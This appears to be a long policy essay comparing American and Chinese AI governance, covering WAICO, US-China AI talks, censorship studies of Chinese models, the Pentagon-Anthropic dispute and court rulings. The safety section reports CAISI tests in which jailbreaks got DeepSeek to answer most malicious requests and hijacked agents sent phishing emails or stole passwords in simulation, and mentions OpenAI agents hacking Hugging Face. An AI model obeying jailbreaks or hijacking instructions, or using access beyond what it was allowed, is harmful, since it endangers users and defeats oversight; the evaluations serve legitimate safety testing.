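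Some members probably joined for those benefits rather than for China's ideas about governance. The researcher Veronika Blablová argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that WAICO's appeal lies in the AI capabilities it might offer, and that Chinese norms may spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 is more worried, and expects WAICO to make China's approach seem normal, including a doctrine of "cyber sovereignty" that leaves states largely free of human rights law online. Basu had written in May that developing countries had not backed the institutions China proposed. The signatures weaken that claim, though a government can sign up for training without adopting Chinese censorship.

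WAICO is only partly consistent with China's support for the UN. It stands outside the UN system, as Caixin Global reported, and Magliveras calls it a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. But its members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and to aligning their work with the UN's. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, adding that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His support makes it hard to describe WAICO as an attack on the UN. However, the 2023 Initiative referred to discussions within the UN framework to establish an institution, and China instead proposed its own at a Shanghai conference and invited others to sign.

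Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly states before UN meetings. Groups of countries often do this, and there is nothing improper about it. WAICO is also not quite the kind of exclusive group that China condemns, since any state may apply and the agreement, unlike Amodei's terms, sets no political conditions. But without such conditions, a government can use AI to repress its citizens and remain a member in good standing.

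### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China has turned directly to the United States on the most dangerous risks. In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI, and officials held the first dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, the presidents agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue".

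Before Trump and Xi met again in November, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At their Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, just after the United States had tightened its chip controls, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

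These commitments still lack detail. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. "Involved" could mean a commander who studies each target or one who approves hundreds an hour. But even modest talks are useful. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former American officials told Chow (2026) that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

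The talks also show that neither side fully follows its own principles. The United States is negotiating over safety with the government that Amodei's coalition would isolate. China is settling some of the most serious questions with the United States alone, without countries such as Kenya and Brazil.

### How Chinese scholars answered Amodei

Amodei published his plan for a coalition of democracies in June 2026, and two Chinese scholars replied within days. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui argue that the plan serves Anthropic's interests. They say compulsory testing would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers but hardly affect Anthropic, which already tests its models heavily. They also interpret the talk of democratic leadership as an attempt to repair Anthropic's relations with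 the Trump administration.

If so, it failed at once. By their account, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models the day after the essay appeared, and Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone. For a country deciding whether to rely on a coalition's AI, that episode is probably a better argument against it than anything about Anthropic's motives, because it shows that a supplier that shares the country's values can still lose permission to serve it overnight.

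Yao and Guo's sharpest objection is that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only in domestic use, which protects Americans from their own government but leaves everyone else exposed. They argue that a plan for the safety of humanity would apply the limit everywhere. Amodei could answer that democracies cannot give up such weapons while their adversaries keep them, but this argument about deterrence gives people in other countries no reason to trust the coalition. Yao and Guo do not ask whether China would accept the limit they want.

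A second reply, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), concerns Anthropic's proposal that leading developers slow down together. It points out that Anthropic made the proposal three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and released new models five days later. It adds that, whatever Anthropic's motives, companies can train models secretly in private data centres, and no independent body exists to check that they have stopped. Anthropic agrees on this point, since it made any pause conditional on verification and on developers in several countries joining.

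### Is China racing to build AGI?

The case for a democratic lead is stronger if China is trying to build AGI first. Anthropic believes Beijing wants to lead, and Amodei warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Ó hÉigeartaigh disagrees in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

Official plans support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its aim is to spread AI through industry to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, has only a cautious line about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less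 like an end goal. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies spend far less than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, according to Transformer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are instead competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robotics.

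The spending gap is weaker evidence of China's intent than it looks, because a country that wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips would also spend less and focus on efficiency. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. That explains what the labs do now, but not what they would do with more chips and capital. The official plans are better evidence of intent, though China could still have a secret programme or change its mind.

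If official doubts about AGI show that China is not racing to build it, they would have to show the same about the United States. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and companies have done most of the racing in the United States.

On balance, the evidence suggests that China was not running a state-led race to AGI, at least up to the spring of 2026. But it does not show that China is content to stay behind. The government still has its 2030 target, and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models without any national AGI programme. A model that can help an attacker break into a power grid is just as dangerous if its developers only wanted to sell office software.

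## Do the records of the United States and China bear out the claims?

Both governments have used and regulated AI long enough to leave a record, but much of the evidence comes from organizations with a stake in the answer, including Anthropic and the US Commerce Department.

### Surveillance and censorship in China

The most serious evidence of misuse comes from Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs, a largely Muslim minority, live. Anthropic writes that security agencies there have systematically used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, but Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that doesn't sell AI, reported much the same in 2019, before Anthropic existed. It reverse-engineered an app used by Xinjiang's police and found that the system behind it flagged people for lawful behaviour such as using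 too much electricity. The Chinese government calls its policies there counter-terrorism. The surveillance is good evidence of what the government is willing to do, but the system relied largely on simple rules for matching records, so it is weaker evidence of how much frontier AI would add.

Censorship is easier to measure, because researchers can put the same questions to Chinese and foreign models. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that had been censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the questions, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while no American model refused more than 3%. One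 Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, a dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot fully explain it. Most of the models dated from 2023. Pan and Xu both disclosed that they own shares in American technology companies.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested newer models with a more precise method. Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Kimi, for example, offered a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the same petition was set in a Chinese city, it steered the user towards official channels.

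| Share of requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86% | 24% | 29% |
| American models | 23% | 0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of a government, but only 24% of requests to express support. Organisation seems to trigger refusals more than criticism does. Earlier researchers found the same pattern in Chinese censorship of social media.

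Neither study proves that regulation caused the refusals, and the American models were also more reluctant to fulfill requests about China. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the gap between requests about China and requests about other places was much smaller, and the models more often dodged requests without openly refusing.

On topics other than Chinese politics, Chinese models are not unusually restrictive. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports refusal rates in English of 2.5% for DeepSeek, 1.2% for GPT-5 and 3.9% for GPT-4.1 in tests on Wikipedia articles. American models can also repeat Chinese propaganda. Fortune (2026) describes a study in Nature in which several GPT and Claude models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. But an American developer can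 filter out such material, while a Chinese developer would break the law by lifting its political restrictions.

### The limits the Pentagon refused

The clearest evidence about the United States concerns the uses of AI that its government would not rule out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that Anthropic and the government mostly did not dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth,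 the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract, so the demand applied to Anthropic's competitors too.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute therefore does not show that the US government uses AI for mass surveillance of its citizens, but it does show that the Pentagon accepts no limit except the law. American law still allows a good deal of surveillance, such as the bulk purchases of personal data that Amodei wanted to ban.

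Anthropic's own partners are a related worry. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* points out that Claude runs on classified networks through Palantir, a data company whose software Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to track down migrants. This does not breach the limits Amodei set for democracies, but he has little control over what else his partners do.

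A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November, so AI's part in the strike remains unclear (Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

At home, China's record of misuse is clearly worse. Its government has built a mass surveillance system and requires censorship by law, while the American government has refused to make a promise. Abroad, the comparison is harder. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing American magazine *Current Affairs*, argues that other countries should care whether a government is aggressive, and that authoritarianism is an internal matter. The essay considers the United States the greater danger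 by that test, citing its wars since 2001, its killing of alleged drug traffickers in the Caribbean, and its seizure of Venezuela's president in January 2026.

This is a serious objection to any argument that assumes democracy guarantees good behaviour. A Venezuelan has more reason to fear American drones than Chinese censors. But a country's record depends on its opportunities as well as its intentions. China has had less ability to use force far from home, and it has never ruled out using force to take Taiwan, which elects its own government. Past restraint is weak evidence of what either country would do with the overwhelming military advantage that Amodei describes.

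### Safety: companies and their governments

The most quoted safety comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three DeepSeek models and four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In one test, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Some of the diverted agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords in a simulated environment.

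CAISI did this work under Trump's AI Action Plan, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Its tests therefore left out any filters DeepSeek adds to its online service. The 94% figure is a fair measure of what someone who downloads the model could do with it, but not of how carefully DeepSeek runs that service.

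By July 2026 the results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a newer model from the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, and none of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it. But across ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, it never refused to help, and it answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Since CAISI's superiors wanted to show that American AI was better, its favourable findings about a Chinese model are especially credible.

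CAISI also warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Chinese companies deserve credit for sharing the benefits of AI through open models, but this openness would make a dangerous model easier to misuse. The same applies to American companies that release their weights.

By Anthropic's count, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published tests of whether their models would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic benefits from the comparison. A company can also test carefully without publishing, but outsiders cannot give it credit for tests they have not seen.

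Nationality explains only part of the difference. The AI Safety Index, published by Tegmark's campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, grades companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, no company did better than a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, but the American companies xAI and Meta were in the same D range as the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026 despite the company's relatively good grade.

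China has had binding national rules on generative AI since August 2023. According to Pan and Xu, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The Cyberspace Administration can fine or shut down companies that disobey. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

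However, much of the "security" in these rules is political. They require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that official audits focused strongly on how models answered politically sensitive questions. A model could pass such an audit and still help a user design a virus. The rules do let a Chinese regulator block a launch, and it could also use that power against models with dangerous capabilities.

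The United States relies more on companies' promises. In September 2026 the White House and AI companies agreed on voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The leading American companies are therefore ahead of most Chinese ones on safety, but largely by choice, and a company under commercial pressure could choose differently.

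### Who can correct them?

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The government could have found another supplier, but Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Days earlier, he had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

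On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that these measures were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government. Judge Rita Lin also held that officials had denied the company a fair hearing and had no sound basis for the label. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin's ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers.

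A month later, the government won a separate case over a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. The appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its systems (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In the reasoning quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic's role in shaping what each new version of Claude will refuse to do could count as a risk, even though the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

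Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. They let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems but reject the wider campaign against the company. Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

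The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about accountability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and filed a brief for the government. But the point does not depend on his politics, since American voters elected Trump, not Amodei. It justifies changing suppliers, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with, but not penalties for criticism. Congress could settle the question by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law.

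The case also shows that many people can publicly challenge the American government. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google.

The government's power over new models has fewer visible checks. In June 2026, an order based on export controls led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models, which it restored on 1 July. An executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, yet Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Amodei and Altman have both called for a power of this kind. But in early November, The Information reported that the administration was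 refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked its developer, and Lin's finding of retaliation makes the second possibility a realistic concern.

Other checks come from the states and from voters. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida had done so in June, alleging that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The courts have not yet ruled on these claims. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, although AI did not seem to decide many races, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). From January they can investigate Trump's AI policy by calling hearings and demanding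 documents.

China has some equivalents, but they mostly restrain companies. Citizens can turn to the courts as well as the regulator. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a safari park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a law professor who had sued it. Chinese law also allows lawsuits against government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, which no election can remove.

Online criticism is also an informal check in China, where leaders have tolerated some of it because it exposes corruption and failed policies. AI could weaken this check, since the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused 42% of requests that criticised a government but did not involve organising anyone.

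### A weakened democracy

"Democracy" is a poor shorthand for trustworthiness if elected leaders can retaliate against critics and keep their AI tests secret. V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that rates political systems, scores elections separately from the restraints that courts and legislatures place on a government. Anyone who relied on those restraints to argue for American leadership in 2024 has to reassess the argument whenever they change.

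Defenders of democratic leadership can argue that even a weakened democracy is easier to correct than an authoritarian state. The events of 2026 give this some support. A company sued the president and won much of its case within six months, and voters then gave the opposition control of Congress. Nothing comparable could happen to Xi Jinping. But correction was slow and partial, and the appeals court deferred heavily to the executive on national security, where misuse of AI could do the most harm. The argument is a reason to trust American institutions while they work, but much less of a reason to trust whichever administration is in power.

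People in other countries trust the United States somewhat more than China to regulate AI. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American institute, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The European Union, which has a binding AI law but few frontier developers, ranked above both at 53%.
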